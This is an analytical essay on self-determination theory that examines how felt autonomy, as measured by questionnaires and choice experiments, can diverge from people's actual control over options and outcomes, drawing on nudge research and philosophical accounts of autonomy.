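# Felt autonomy and actual control in self-determination research

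## What self-determination theory means by autonomy, and what control over an outcome is

Self-determination theory is a theory of human motivation. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed it at the University of Rochester, starting from the question of why people do things for their own sake. Over more than four decades, they and their colleagues broadened it into an account of what people need in order to do well. Researchers now use it to study teaching, parenting, health care, work, sport and technology. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) counted 33 new articles on the theory in 2000, 333 in 2010 and 1,795 in 2020.

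Self-determination theory centres on three psychological needs. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, define autonomy as "a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions", competence as a feeling of mastery, and relatedness as a sense of belonging and connection. They hold that meeting these needs promotes wellbeing and a better kind of motivation, and that thwarting any one of them is harmful. All three definitions describe the person's own experience.

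Teachers, doctors, managers and others in similar positions support autonomy when they encourage people to act willingly. According to Ryan and Deci, a teacher does this by trying to understand her students' points of view, offering them meaningful choices, and explaining her reasons when she requires something. They describe a study by Reeve and Jang (2006) that compared what teachers did in class with the motivation students reported. Eight kinds of behaviour were associated with more autonomous motivation, including listening, acknowledging students' perspectives, encouraging effort, giving hints to students who were stuck and making time for independent work. Issuing directives, telling students the answers and using words like "should" were associated with less. Apart from making time for independent work, the eight behaviours concern how a teacher treats her students rather than how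 much they decide, since she has largely set their tasks.

There is plenty of evidence that such support is beneficial, but some kinds are stronger than others. Black and Deci (2000) found that college science students who rated their lab instructors as more autonomy-supportive got higher grades, after allowing for earlier grades and admission-test scores. But the ratings came from the students, and those who enjoy a course may well rate its instructor more favorably. Reeve and Tseng (2011) avoided this problem by exposing students to a supportive, neutral or controlling teacher and then measuring cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva. Compared with the neutral teacher, the controlling one raised cortisol and the supportive one lowered it. As Ryan and Deci describe them, neither study measured how much the students could actually decide.

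If people do well when their actions feel like their own, someone could try to produce that feeling while keeping control of the options, the choice or the result. How far this could go depends partly on what self-determination theorists think the feeling is.

### Autonomy as willingness

Autonomy has traditionally connoted independence and a certain individualism in philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Deci and Ryan (1987) use the word differently in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, where it "connotes an inner endorsement of one's actions", the sense that what one does comes from oneself. In *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, Bradshaw and Ryan explicitly distinguish autonomy from freedom, independence and individualism, which they say people commonly confuse with it.

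The idea has roots in the work of the psychologist de Charms, who in 1968 sorted intentional acts by their perceived locus of causality, meaning whether people see their action as starting in themselves or in an outside force. He called people who see it as starting in themselves "origins" and the others "pawns". In *Building a Science of Motivated Persons*, Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) extend this distinction into a continuum of motives. A student may revise for an examination because her father pays her for good marks (external regulation) or because she would be ashamed to fail (introjected regulation), and they class both motives as controlled. They class her motivation as autonomous if she revises because she accepts that the subject is worth knowing (identified regulation), because knowing it also fits the rest of what she values (integrated regulation), or because it interests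 her (intrinsic motivation). They class motivation by shame as controlled even when nobody else is pressing her, because she experiences the pressure as something that acts on her.

So a person can follow someone else's advice autonomously. Deci and Ryan discuss a patient who takes up a therapist's suggestion out of deference to the therapist's authority. They say he acts intentionally, but not autonomously until the action is "self-initiated and grasped as one's own solution". Read strictly, the requirement of self-initiation would rule out nearly all advice-taking, since the adviser starts it. *Young University Students’ Academic Self-Regulation Profiles and Their Associated Procrastination*, which draws on Ryan and Deci's later work, drops that requirement. It defines people as autonomous when they willingly comply or wholeheartedly consent, as long as they would also endorse their motives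 on reflection, and it allows those motives to come from outside. This definition seems better, because a convinced patient differs from the deferential one in seeing the point of what he is doing, and it hardly matters who thought of it.

The definition does not require options either. Deci and Ryan say that by "choice" they do not mean a decision among alternatives. Ryan and Deci add that some choices do nothing for autonomy, such as a choice between things one does not want or a choice with a subtle pressure built into it, and that "one can have no options and still feel autonomy", provided that the one available course seems worthwhile or interesting. This makes sense, since a man with a burst appendix has only one reasonable course, and it would be odd to call him unfree for agreeing to the operation. But so far the definition does not address the case of a person who has only one option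 because someone else removed the others.

Deci and Ryan also had a theoretical reason for looking at experience first. They argued in 1987 that circumstances do not straightforwardly determine what people do. The critical element is the meaning a person gives those circumstances, which they call functional significance. Their main example is rewards. When experimenters reward people for doing an interesting task, those people tend to lose interest in it once the rewards stop, presumably because they experience the reward as a means of controlling them. But a reward for good performance can preserve interest when the experimenter plays down the controlling side and stresses what the reward shows about the person's competence. If meaning is the critical element, then who controls an outcome affects people's motivation largely through how they interpret that control, and someone who arranges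 the circumstances skilfully enough can influence their interpretation.

Ryan and colleagues argue that autonomy is more than a subjective phenomenon. They describe it as a way of functioning that appears in physiology, brain activity, behaviour and experience together. They also hold that the sense of acting willingly is no illusion, since people can directly tell when they are the origins of their actions. Even if Ryan and colleagues are right, a woman may know that she is acting willingly and still be mistaken about who chose the options she was given, because her sense of acting willingly gives her no information about that.

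Researchers have often assessed people's motives through self-reports. Bradshaw and Ryan accept that a few questionnaire items are often an effective measure of autonomy, but also that such items miss the full breadth of what the theory means by it. The items capture felt autonomy, or perceived autonomy, which is a person's own report that an action is willingly theirs.

### Three questions about control

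Actual control is the power a person has over an outcome. Self-determination researchers use "control" differently, to mean pressure on a person, so a controlling teacher is one who pressures students. Actual control also differs from the belief that one has such power, which Deci and Ryan call perceived control over outcomes. They point out that this belief does not guarantee autonomy. A person with anorexia who abstains from food, for example, acts quite intentionally but feels compelled.

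How much actual control a person has depends on who set the options, what led them to choose one, and whether that choice determines the outcome.

A parent asks a small child whether she would like to go to bed at half past seven or at eight. The child picks eight and goes to bed then. Nobody pushed her towards either time and her pick settled the matter, but the parent had already ruled out nine o'clock. This is option setting, which means deciding which options another person can choose from. It is also common in experiments on choice. Bains, Spaulding and colleagues (2025) had 49 young adults read extracts from 32 unfamiliar books that the researchers had selected. On half the trials the reader picked one of two covers, and on the other half a computer picked. Even with so narrow a choice, readers enjoyed the extracts a little more when they had picked (5.31 against 5.04 on a nine-point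 scale) and would pay somewhat more for the book (£8.55 against £7.99). Some of that gain may come from fit, since a reader who picks can avoid a cover that puts her off, and the study measured enjoyment rather than felt autonomy.

Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020), in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, asked people to imagine moving into a new flat and receiving a list of 14 "green" amenities, each of which would add between 2 and 10 dollars to the monthly rent. In one version of the list, every amenity was already ticked. The tenant can untick any of them, so her options are open and her selection determines what she gets. But if she signs without looking closely, she will pay between 28 and 140 dollars more each month, in good part because of the form's layout.

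The terms for this come from public policy debate. Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented. A default is the option that takes effect if the person choosing does nothing, which for this tenant means all 14 amenities. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour while leaving every option open and incentives unchanged. Ticking the boxes in advance is a nudge, and so is moving the fruit in a kiosk to the till, where people buy on impulse. A form with no ticks also has a default, which is no amenities, so the landlord cannot avoid having a choice architecture and can only choose which one to use and for what purpose.

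Steering means influencing which available option a person selects without removing any. Nudging and argument are both ways of steering. A friend who explains why the solar panels would pay for themselves steers the tenant, just as the ticked box does. But the friend's reasons work through the tenant's judgement, and she can reject them, while the ticked box may influence her without her noticing. It is therefore worth asking what moved a selection, not only whether something did. Wachner and colleagues cite the philosopher Bovens for the objection that people might not want such undetected features to influence their decisions. They also report that writers on nudging have used "autonomy" to mean at least three things: freedom of choice, agency, and self-constitution, which is a person's ability to realise her own goals. A default can leave freedom of choice intact and still raise doubts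 about agency. Wachner and colleagues distinguish a person's sense of autonomy from her actual autonomy, and study only how autonomous people expect to feel.

In a last example, a town council invites residents to choose between two designs for the main square after it has already signed a contract to build one of them. A resident may find both designs attractive, study them without pressure and choose entirely for his own reasons, but the council will build the same design whatever he chooses. This is an illusory choice, one presented as real although the selection does not affect the outcome. Control over an outcome can also be partial. In an honest vote among ten thousand residents, each ballot counts but is very unlikely to decide the result, so the resident would have a small share of control rather than none.

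A person can thus lose control at any one of the three points while keeping it at the other two, so a single rating of "high" or "low" leaves out much of this detail. The rating is still useful for comparing control with felt autonomy.

### Where feeling and control come apart

| | High actual control | Low actual control |
|---|---|---|
| **High felt autonomy** | A woman learns the cello because she loves it, with a teacher she found herself, and can stop when she likes. | A resident gladly picks a design for the square after the council has signed the contract. |
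| **Low felt autonomy** | A freelancer sets her own hours and works every weekend because she feels guilty when she rests. | A warehouse worker takes the night shift because his manager will otherwise dismiss him. |

The cellist and the warehouse worker are easy cases because their felt autonomy matches their actual control. Self-determination theory describes people like the freelancer especially well. Nobody restricts her, and a wider choice of working hours would not help her, because introjected pressure drives her. Measuring only her actual control would not reveal this problem.

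The man with the burst appendix belongs in the same cell as the resident, because he also has little control and may also report that he acts willingly. But he agrees to the operation knowing his situation, while the resident's willingness rests on a false belief about what his form will do. The two could give identical answers to a questionnaire. The requirement that a person would endorse his motives on reflection might distinguish them, if reflection includes learning the facts. The patient has nothing further to discover, while the resident might be furious when he learned what his form does. So a defender of the theory can fairly say that the resident was never fully autonomous in its sense, whatever he reported, but this reply concedes that the questionnaire can fail to measure autonomy as the theory defines it.

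The resident's case also matters for ethics. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant allows us to make use of other people, as we do when we hire a plumber, but requires us to also respect them as beings with purposes and judgement of their own. The council uses the resident to make a settled plan look publicly approved, and it invites his judgement only to ignore it. His feeling of having chosen freely cannot show that the council respected him, because the council produced that feeling by deceiving him about the contract.

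## What the autonomy questionnaires ask

Some autonomy questionnaires ask about a person's life in general, others ask about a task the person has just finished, and others ask people to rate a teacher, doctor or manager instead of themselves. What researchers ask matters because a resident whose council has already signed a contract and a patient who understands his operation could report the same willingness.

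### The statements and the scales

*The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)* (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Soenens and colleagues, 2020) presents the usual general measure, a list of 24 statements, with its translations and history. Respondents rate how true each statement is at this point in their lives, from 1 ("not true at all") to 5 ("completely true"). Eight statements concern autonomy. Four measure satisfaction of the need and four measure its frustration, because a person can lack satisfaction without being frustrated. A child may have little interest in a school task, for instance, without doing it against her will.

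In the laboratory, researchers often use the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022), a questionnaire about an activity that participants have just done. It has 45 statements in seven groups, and experimenters use only the groups they need. Participants rate each statement from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("very true"). Seven statements measure perceived choice, which Reeve, Nix and Hamm treat as one of three components of felt self-determination, along with volition and perceived locus of causality. Five of the seven describe a lack of choice, so the experimenter subtracts those answers from 8 before averaging so that a higher score means more perceived choice.

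Climate questionnaires measure how much autonomy support people believe they are getting. Students rate 15 statements about an instructor from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree") on the Learning Climate Questionnaire, which appears in the Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Perceived Autonomy Support* (2022). Black and Deci used it in their study of science students' grades. Patients rate their doctors and nurses on a similar form, and *Health-Care, Self-Determination Theory Packet* (Williams, Ryan and Deci, 2022) includes six-statement versions for smoking, diet, exercise and drinking. The Center also has a version for employees, with statements such as "My manager provides me with choices and options about my work".

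The table shows how the autonomy statements of the needs scale, the perceived-choice statements of the inventory and the smoking version of the health-care form relate to the three questions about actual control. Those questions are who set the options, what influenced the choice, and whether the choice determines what happens.

| Questionnaire | Statement | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Needs scale | "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" | Options, as a general impression |
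| Needs scale | "I feel that my decisions reflect what I really want"; "I feel my choices express who I really am" | What moved the selection, as far as the person can tell |
| Needs scale | "I feel I have been doing what really interests me" | None of the three |
| Needs scale | "I feel forced to do many things I wouldn't choose to do" | Options, and what moved the selection |
| Needs scale | "Most of the things I do feel like 'I have to'"; "I feel pressured to do too many things"; "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations" | What moved the selection, if the person notices the pressure |
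| Inventory | "I believe I had some choice about doing this activity"; "I didn't really have a choice about doing this task" | Options, meaning whether the person could have declined |
| Inventory | "I did this activity because I had no choice" | Options, and what moved the selection |
| Inventory | "I felt like it was not my own choice to do this task"; "I felt like I had to do this"; "I did this activity because I had to"; "I did this activity because I wanted to" | What moved the selection, as far as the person can tell |
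| Health-care form | Practitioners have provided choices and options about smoking, "including not quitting" | Options |
| Health-care form | Practitioners understand how the patient sees things, convey confidence in him, listen to how he would like to do things and encourage questions | None of the three |
| Health-care form | Practitioners try to understand how the patient sees his smoking before suggesting changes | What moved the selection, since it concerns how they steer |

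### What the statements leave out

None of the statements in the table are about whether a person's choice decides what happens. The resident who believes the council's invitation could answer every relevant statement honestly and get a high score.

The original pool of 42 statements for the needs scale included one that comes closer to asking about actual control, "I feel like I have a real say in the things I do", and another about having people tell you what to do. Neither is among the final 24. The researchers reduced the pool by factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. This is a sensible way to build a consistent measure of one feeling. It would also tend to discard a statement about power if people often had power without the feeling, or the feeling without power, although the researchers may have dropped this one for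 some other reason. Keeping it would not have helped much with the resident, because he also feels that he has a real say.

Small differences in wording can change what a statement measures. The first statement in the Dutch version for children means "I feel free in the things I do", while the English version has "I feel free to choose which activities I do". A girl whose parents pick all her activities, and who enjoys them, could agree with the Dutch statement and disagree with the English one. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues note that nobody has formally validated the English children's version.

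A Dutch version for adults with an intellectual disability is worded even more simply. Its first statement means roughly "In my life I can do as I please" and doesn't mention feeling. A man in a care home might answer it by recalling what the staff let him do, and a visitor could partly check his answer against the house rules. Frielink, Schuengel and Embregts (2019) found evidence that this version is valid and reliable for people with a mild intellectual disability. So at least some statements can be worded as claims about a person's life and still get usable answers, even from people who find questionnaires difficult.

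The climate questionnaires mostly concern how considerate the other person is. Students rate whether the instructor provides choices and options, but also whether he understands, accepts and cares about them, handles people's emotions well and answers questions fully. If a student gives her instructor the lowest mark for providing choices and the most favourable answer to each of the other 14 statements, his average is 6.6 out of 7. On the six-statement version, which also has only one statement about options, it is 6.0. An instructor who decides everything himself, but does so warmly, can therefore get a very high score for autonomy support.

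An instructor's score can also rise because of how he steers students. Students rate whether their instructor tries to understand their point of view before suggesting a different approach. Good teachers do this, and most people would prefer it to being given instructions, but skilled salesmen do it too. The item does not distinguish an instructor who learns a student's point of view to help her from one who learns it to persuade her more effectively.

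The statement about smoking is better in one respect, because patients rate whether practitioners offered them choices "including not quitting", presumably the option a doctor would least like them to take. If a doctor offers only a choice between nicotine patches and gum, a patient who reads the statement carefully should give a low mark. The other forms could have included something similar, such as a question about whether students could have declined a topic altogether. Still, patients can only rate the options they know about, so a doctor's score won't fall for failing to mention a treatment they have never heard of.

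Shorter scales are unlikely to help. Martela and Ryan (2024) found that scales with a single item for each need related to other variables almost exactly as well as longer scales did, and they recommend the single-item scales for studies that need very brief measures. According to the center's notes on the inventory, however, scales with several items "consistently outperform" single items. If Martela and Ryan are right, the extra autonomy statements on a longer scale probably add little, and a researcher who wanted to learn about control would need a different kind of statement.

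### What this means for the evidence on wellbeing

Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) validated the needs scale in Peru, China, Belgium and the United States. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues report that people with higher need satisfaction had more life satisfaction and vitality, while people with more need frustration had more depressive symptoms. The pattern held even for people who did not particularly want their needs met. This is good evidence that felt autonomy is associated with wellbeing in different societies, but it does not show whether people benefit from the feeling itself, from the actual control that often produces it, or from both.

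An illustration with invented numbers makes the difficulty clearer. Let C be a person's actual control and S be staging, which here means anything that makes a choice feel free without giving the person more power, such as a friendly form or a menu of trivial options. Let F be felt autonomy and W wellbeing, and suppose that

F = 0.5C + 0.5S

W = 0.4F + cC

The letter c stands for whatever actual control contributes to wellbeing apart from the feeling. It might be above zero because people with control can pick the job, treatment or flat that suits them, whether or not they feel free. Putting the first equation into the second gives

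W = (0.2 + c)C + 0.2S

One unit of staging adds 0.2 to wellbeing, and one unit of real control adds 0.2 plus c. If c is zero, a council could replace control with the same amount of staging and its residents would be no worse off. If c is 0.3, they would lose 0.3 in wellbeing for each unit replaced.

A researcher who measures only felt autonomy (F) and wellbeing (W) cannot tell these cases apart, because both can produce the same slope. If the feeling itself has an effect of 0.4, and control and staging vary independently and by the same amount among the people in her study, W rises by 0.7 for each unit of F when c is 0.3, and by 0.4 when c is zero. But she does not know the effect of the feeling in advance, and she would also see a slope of 0.7 if that effect were 0.7 and control did nothing beyond the feeling. A unit of control or staging would then add 0.35 to W, whereas with c at 0.3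 a unit of control adds 0.5 and a unit of staging adds 0.2. The scatter around the line would not distinguish them either, because many other things affect wellbeing. To separate the two explanations, she would need to measure control as well, or vary control and staging separately.

The illustration leaves out what happens when people discover the staging, and it treats each effect as linear. It is meant only to show that a strong link between felt autonomy and wellbeing is compatible with very different answers about control.

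Van Petegem, Soenens and colleagues (2015) gave adolescents a story in which parents made a request. The request was the same in each version, but its tone was controlling, neutral or autonomy-supportive. The tone affected how frustrated the adolescents' need for autonomy was, and that frustration made them more inclined to resist. This suggests that tone alone can change felt autonomy, the S in the first equation. But the parents were imaginary, and a teenager with real parents would also know what happened the last time she refused.

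Chen, Van Assche and colleagues (2015) surveyed poor Chinese migrant workers with insecure finances and South African students living in unsafe surroundings. Satisfaction of each need predicted wellbeing even after they allowed for how secure people felt, and the link was no weaker among the insecure. So felt autonomy does not seem to benefit only people who are comfortable. But the researchers did not allow for how far a worker could change her hours, pay or employer, which may differ greatly between migrant workers with the same fears about money.

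Research on patients has stronger outcome measures. In a study of people with diabetes, Williams, Freedman and Deci (1998) found that those who experienced their clinic as more autonomy-supportive felt more able to follow their treatment, and that this feeling predicted better control of their blood glucose. Blood glucose is not self-reported, so the result cannot come merely from some patients answering every question positively. But the clinics that patients rated highly may also have given them more say over their diet and medication, and a regimen that a patient helped to design is probably easier to follow. The study cannot show how much of the benefit came from patients having more say.

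### Ryan and Deci's defence

Ryan and Deci could object that this argument confuses the measure of autonomy with autonomy itself. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) defines autonomy literally, as regulation by the self, and its opposite as "regulation that occurs without self-endorsement". In later work, Ryan and colleagues describe a person who acts autonomously as willingly engaged "with awareness and congruence". On these definitions, the resident lacks awareness, because his feeling of choosing freely depends on his not knowing about the contract. A person who feels free only because she has pushed some pressure out of mind lacks congruence. So the theory does not imply that a council can give people autonomy by staging a choice.

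This is a good defence of the theory. It also defends the evidence only if the scales can detect the difference, which they do better for pressure than for ignorance.

Researchers have several ways to detect pressure. Four statements on the needs scale, those measuring autonomy frustration, are about it. The health-care packet also includes a questionnaire on people's reasons, in which a smoker rates motives for not smoking such as "Because I feel pressure from others to not smoke" and "Because I would feel guilty or ashamed of myself if I smoked". Researchers can calculate a single index by subtracting the average for controlled reasons from the average for autonomous ones. Someone who gives up cigarettes out of shame will get a low score even if nobody is pressuring her, which is consistent with the theory.

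People may also feel pressure without reporting it, and self-determination researchers look for this by comparing self-reports with behaviour. Ryan, Koestner and Deci (1991) studied people who were ego-involved in a task, meaning that their self-esteem depended on how well they did. These people kept going during a free period, when they could have stopped, but how long they persisted did not correlate with how much interest they reported. According to the center's notes on the inventory, researchers can be confident they are measuring intrinsic motivation only when behaviour and self-report correlate. The notes add that correlations between reported effort or interest and actual behaviour are often around 0.4, which means that one accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in the other. They also mention that self-presentation and reactance, the urge to resist pressure, may affect people's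 answers.

Comparing reported interest with behaviour shows something about a group, but it would be hard to use on one person. It also fails to detect ignorance. A deceived resident who likes the designs may well take the leaflet home and study it in his free time, so his behaviour would match his reported interest. This kind of deception works by leaving his willingness intact, so checking his willingness will not uncover it.

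The scales also have no statements about what the person knew. One statement in the reasons questionnaire comes close, where a smoker rates how true it is that he has "carefully thought about it". He could rate this as very true after weeks of thinking about facts his doctor had selected. For their experiments on nudges, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder adapted a four-statement scale from exercise research, with statements like "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself". A person can hardly judge that statement well if she does not know what influenced her choice.

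In many ordinary classrooms and clinics, the scales seem to be reasonable stand-ins for autonomy in the theory's full sense. Most teachers do not stage choices on purpose, and students who feel free in class are probably, on average, freer than students who do not. This is much less convincing where somebody has a reason to raise the score and an easier way to do it than handing over control, because the correlation between feeling free and being free may not hold there. If a manager's bonus depends on how his team rates him for offering choices, he can offer more of the choices that do not matter.

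A second reply is that people rarely stay unaware that a choice made no difference. The needs scale covers a person's current life, and over months people may find out which of their choices mattered and come to feel less free. Residents will see which design the council used when it builds the square. But people never discover many of these arrangements, and residents who picked the winning design may go on believing they helped to choose it.

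### The contented slave

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before the questionnaires existed. A man in slavery might have a kind owner who asks for his opinion and rarely overrules him. Having grown up wanting roughly what he gets, he would sincerely call himself content. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if freedom consisted in satisfying one's desires, a person could become freer by getting rid of desires. By that standard, the enslaved man may be freer than an ambitious employee.

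The story has to include sincerity because real reports of contentment under slavery were unreliable. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in 1845 that enslaved people asked about their masters almost always said they were contented, because they could be punished for telling the truth. Researchers today guard against a milder form of this problem. For example, Williams and colleagues tell patients that their doctors and nurses will not see their answers.

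Even if the man answers sincerely, he has very little actual control. The owner set the options, the man's wants formed under the owner's power, and his selections take effect only until the owner objects. On the needs scale, he could still give fives for satisfaction and ones for frustration. The inventory might detect his lack of control somewhat better. If he has just brought in the harvest, he could agree both that he did it because he wanted to and that he did not really have a choice, and his average would be somewhere in the middle. He is not deceived about his position, so his response to a statement about whether he could have refused can reflect it. The resident's answers would not reveal his position even on the inventory.

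On some accounts, a person is autonomous when she endorses her own motives. These accounts make it somewhat hard to deny that the man's contentment makes him autonomous, and they resemble what Ryan and Deci write about self-endorsement.

Harry Frankfurt proposed the basic structure in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires, including desires about which desires should move them. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes he did not act on that desire, while a willing addict is glad to want it. Frankfurt held that the willing addict's will is not free, since he would act on his craving whatever he thought of it, but that he still takes the drug freely because he identifies with the desire. In a later essay, Frankfurt added that it does not matter how a person came to identify with what moves him.

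So for Frankfurt, a slave who wholeheartedly stands behind his motives could act freely in serving. People given an engineered sense of choice would also act freely, provided it really led them to identify with what they were doing. A resident who wants to pick the design with the trees, and is happy to be moved by that want, acts freely regardless of the contract. One could still criticise the council for lying, but not for undermining the resident's freedom in Frankfurt's sense. It seems wrong to ignore how people came to identify with their motives, since anyone good enough at producing identification could then make people free by conditioning them.

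Gerald Dworkin required procedural independence as well as endorsement, meaning that a person's reflection must not be the product of influences, such as hypnosis or manipulation, that undermine his critical faculties. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) he emphasized the ability to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. A monk who chooses a life of strict obedience can be autonomous in this sense. The slave's autonomy depends on how he came to be content. He lacks procedural independence if his owner raised him never to question his place, but he may have it if he has considered his situation critically and accepts it.

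For engineered choices, Dworkin's condition separates the friend's argument about solar panels from the pre-ticked list of amenities more clearly than Frankfurt's does, because the argument engages the tenant's critical faculties and the ticked boxes may bypass them. But it is hard to say how much influence is too much. A tenant who glances at the form, sees 14 ticks and shrugs still has her capacity to reflect but has not used it. If the landlord designed the form in the hope that she would not, it would be strange to conclude that her autonomy was intact.

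In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argues that whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends mainly on how the desire developed. Roughly, she is autonomous if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process. Her lack of resistance must not result from something that prevents her from reflecting, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

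Christman's condition works well for the ticked boxes. The tenant can ask herself whether she would still want the amenities if she knew how she had ended up with them. If she would be annoyed to learn that she was paying 140 dollars a month because of a layout, the arrangement fails the condition. The condition applies less directly to the resident. He formed his preference for the design with the trees properly, by looking at both plans and thinking about them without pressure, but he wrongly believed that picking it would have an effect. The condition covers this deception only if one applies it to his wish to take part in the consultation, which arose from a false invitation and which he would presumably disown if he learned of the contract.

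Christman's account still has trouble with the contented slave. If someone explains to the slave how slavery shaped his wants, and he reflects on this clearly and still does not mind, the account would count him as autonomous with respect to those wants. Critics think this shows that autonomy depends on more than the history of a person's desires. Marina Oshana argued in 1998 that it also requires a social position in which other people cannot simply overrule a person, so a slave lacks autonomy however he feels and however he came to feel it. In this report's terms, she makes actual control part of autonomy. Her view gives the right answer about the slave, but it may also imply that Dworkin's monk lacks autonomy, along with the patient who leaves every decision to his surgeon.

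Christman's condition is more practical for research than the others because it can be turned into something like an experiment. Researchers can tell people how their choice was arranged and then ask them again. If a resident still felt that he had chosen freely after reading the contract, his answer would be much better evidence than the one he gave on the original form. The questionnaires described here don't include this step, so a person could score high on them and still lose the feeling of having chosen freely once he learned how the choice was arranged.

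## Laboratory experiments with choices that change little or nothing

Surveys can show that people who feel free also tend to do well, but not what made them feel free. Experiments can reveal more about the cause because researchers control the choices people get. Since the 1970s, psychologists have let some people choose, told others what to do, and compared how interested each group became in the task. Many of the choices were very small, and a few were hardly choices at all, so these experiments can help identify the least control that still has an effect.

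In the usual procedure, the experimenter lets one group choose something about a task, gives the other group no say, and has everybody do the task. The experimenter then says the session is over, makes an excuse to leave the room, and secretly records how long each person carries on with the task when there are other interesting things to do. Researchers infer more intrinsic motivation the longer people carry on. Many also ask how interesting or enjoyable the task was, or whether people would do it again.

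People who choose will probably pick better puzzles, though, and a good puzzle is interesting whoever picked it. Zuckerman, Porac and colleagues (1978), in *On the Importance of Self-Determination for Intrinsically-Motivated Behavior*, dealt with this by yoking, which means pairing each person who chooses with one who does not. They put 80 adults in pairs, and one member of each pair picked three puzzles out of six and decided how much time to give each. The other got the same puzzles and times, without knowing that there were other puzzles. In the free period, the choosers spent longer on puzzles, and they were also more willing to do the task again. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), who later pooled 41 experiments in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, put the difference in time at 0.48 standard deviations and the difference in willingness at 0.64. A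 standard deviation measures how widely people in a group differ, and psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.5 medium-sized.

The choosers had real control in two of three respects. Nobody seems to have pushed them towards particular puzzles, and they worked on the ones they picked. But the experimenters chose the six puzzles on offer, so a chooser who disliked all of them was no better off than her partner.

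Gagné and Deci (2005), in *Self-determination theory and work motivation*, cite this experiment as evidence that choice increases feelings of autonomy and shifts the perceived locus of causality from outside the person to inside. That may well be what happened, but the two results that Patall and colleagues take from the experiment are time spent and willingness to continue, not reports of feeling free. In the theory, the feeling explains why the choosers carried on.

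Yoking also doesn't ensure that both groups like their puzzles equally. Patall and colleagues write that it perfectly controls for the task, but it only ensures that both groups do the same puzzles. Suppose Anna would enjoy a word puzzle at 7 out of 10 and a number puzzle at 4, while Ben's tastes are the reverse. Anna picks the word puzzle, so Ben, her yoked partner, has to do it too and enjoys it at 4. The experimenter sees a difference of three points even if the act of choosing did nothing for Anna. Some partners will share the chooser's tastes, so the average error is smaller than this, but it always favours the choosers. Anna's advantage is a real benefit of control, since she got the puzzle that suited her, but it isn't evidence about the feeling of having chosen. Studying that feeling requires a choice that leaves the task more or less as it was.

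### How much choosing adds

Patall and colleagues looked for every experiment, published or not, that gave some people a choice about a task and then measured their intrinsic motivation for it. They found 41 studies from 1974 to 2004, with 46 separate samples, all from the United States and Canada. Of 91 overall comparisons, 78 favoured choice.

They calculated each average in two ways. A fixed-effect average assumes that all the experiments estimate one true effect and that their results differ only because of who happened to take part. A random-effects average allows the true effect to vary between experiments. The results varied far more than chance could explain, so the random-effects averages are safer to rely on. For intrinsic motivation, the fixed-effect average was 0.30 and the random-effects average was 0.36, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.46. If the scores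 follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means a randomly picked chooser would be more motivated than a randomly picked non-chooser about 60 times in 100.

Part of this probably reflects which studies get published. The average was 0.46 in published studies and 0.26 in unpublished ones, many of which were dissertations. Patall and colleagues also used a statistical method to check for a lopsided spread of results and fill in the small or negative ones that seemed to be missing. With ten such results added, the average fell to 0.24, or about 57 times in 100, so choosing still seems to help, but modestly.

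They reported results for nine outcomes, but not for felt autonomy. The closest outcome was felt pressure or tension, which choice hardly changed (−0.08). Only three samples measured it, so the interval is too wide to rule out a useful reduction or a harmful increase. Choice had a much clearer effect on how competent people felt at the task, averaging 0.59 across eight samples, with every comparison positive.

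Small choices may therefore motivate people largely by making them feel capable rather than free. An experiment by Waterschoot, Vansteenkiste and Soenens (2019), which gave children choice in a painting activity, fits this explanation. Having a choice did not make highly indecisive children feel more competent, or raise their intrinsic motivation by way of competence. Self-determination theorists can accept this explanation, since competence is one of their three needs, but it would make an increase in motivation after a choice weaker evidence of increased felt autonomy than they often take it to be.

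### A choice with a hint in it

In 1977, Swann and Pittman ran two experiments that gave some children a choice mostly in name. The experimenter told these children that they could pick from several games. The experimenter then added that since they were already sitting in front of the drawing game, they could just play that one, but the choice was entirely theirs. The comparison group had to draw. In a free period afterwards, the researchers recorded which children went back to drawing.

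The experimenters set the options, and their hint did much to determine which one a child chose. A child who asked for another game could apparently still have played it, but the researchers would have left her out of the results, because they compared only children who drew.

In the first experiment, with 60 children, choice had a positive effect overall (0.58). The effect was very large among the 20 children who got no reward for drawing (1.53) and nearly disappeared among the 40 who were rewarded (0.14). So a child may become much keener on a game when an adult steers her towards it but tells her the choice is hers. Patall and colleagues cite the paper among their evidence that even apparently trivial choices motivate people.

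The second experiment, with 26 children, found the opposite. Children given the steered choice were much less likely to return to drawing than children given none. Patall and colleagues calculated the effect as −1.04, the most negative overall result in their collection. The treatment of the comparison children may explain the difference. In the first experiment, they knew about the other games and the experimenter refused them a choice. In the second, the experimenter assigned them to drawing without mentioning any alternatives. Perhaps the refusal in the first experiment discouraged the comparison children, rather than the steered choice encouraging the others. With so few children, the second result may also be due to chance. Together, the two experiments are poor evidence that a choice steered by a hint works.

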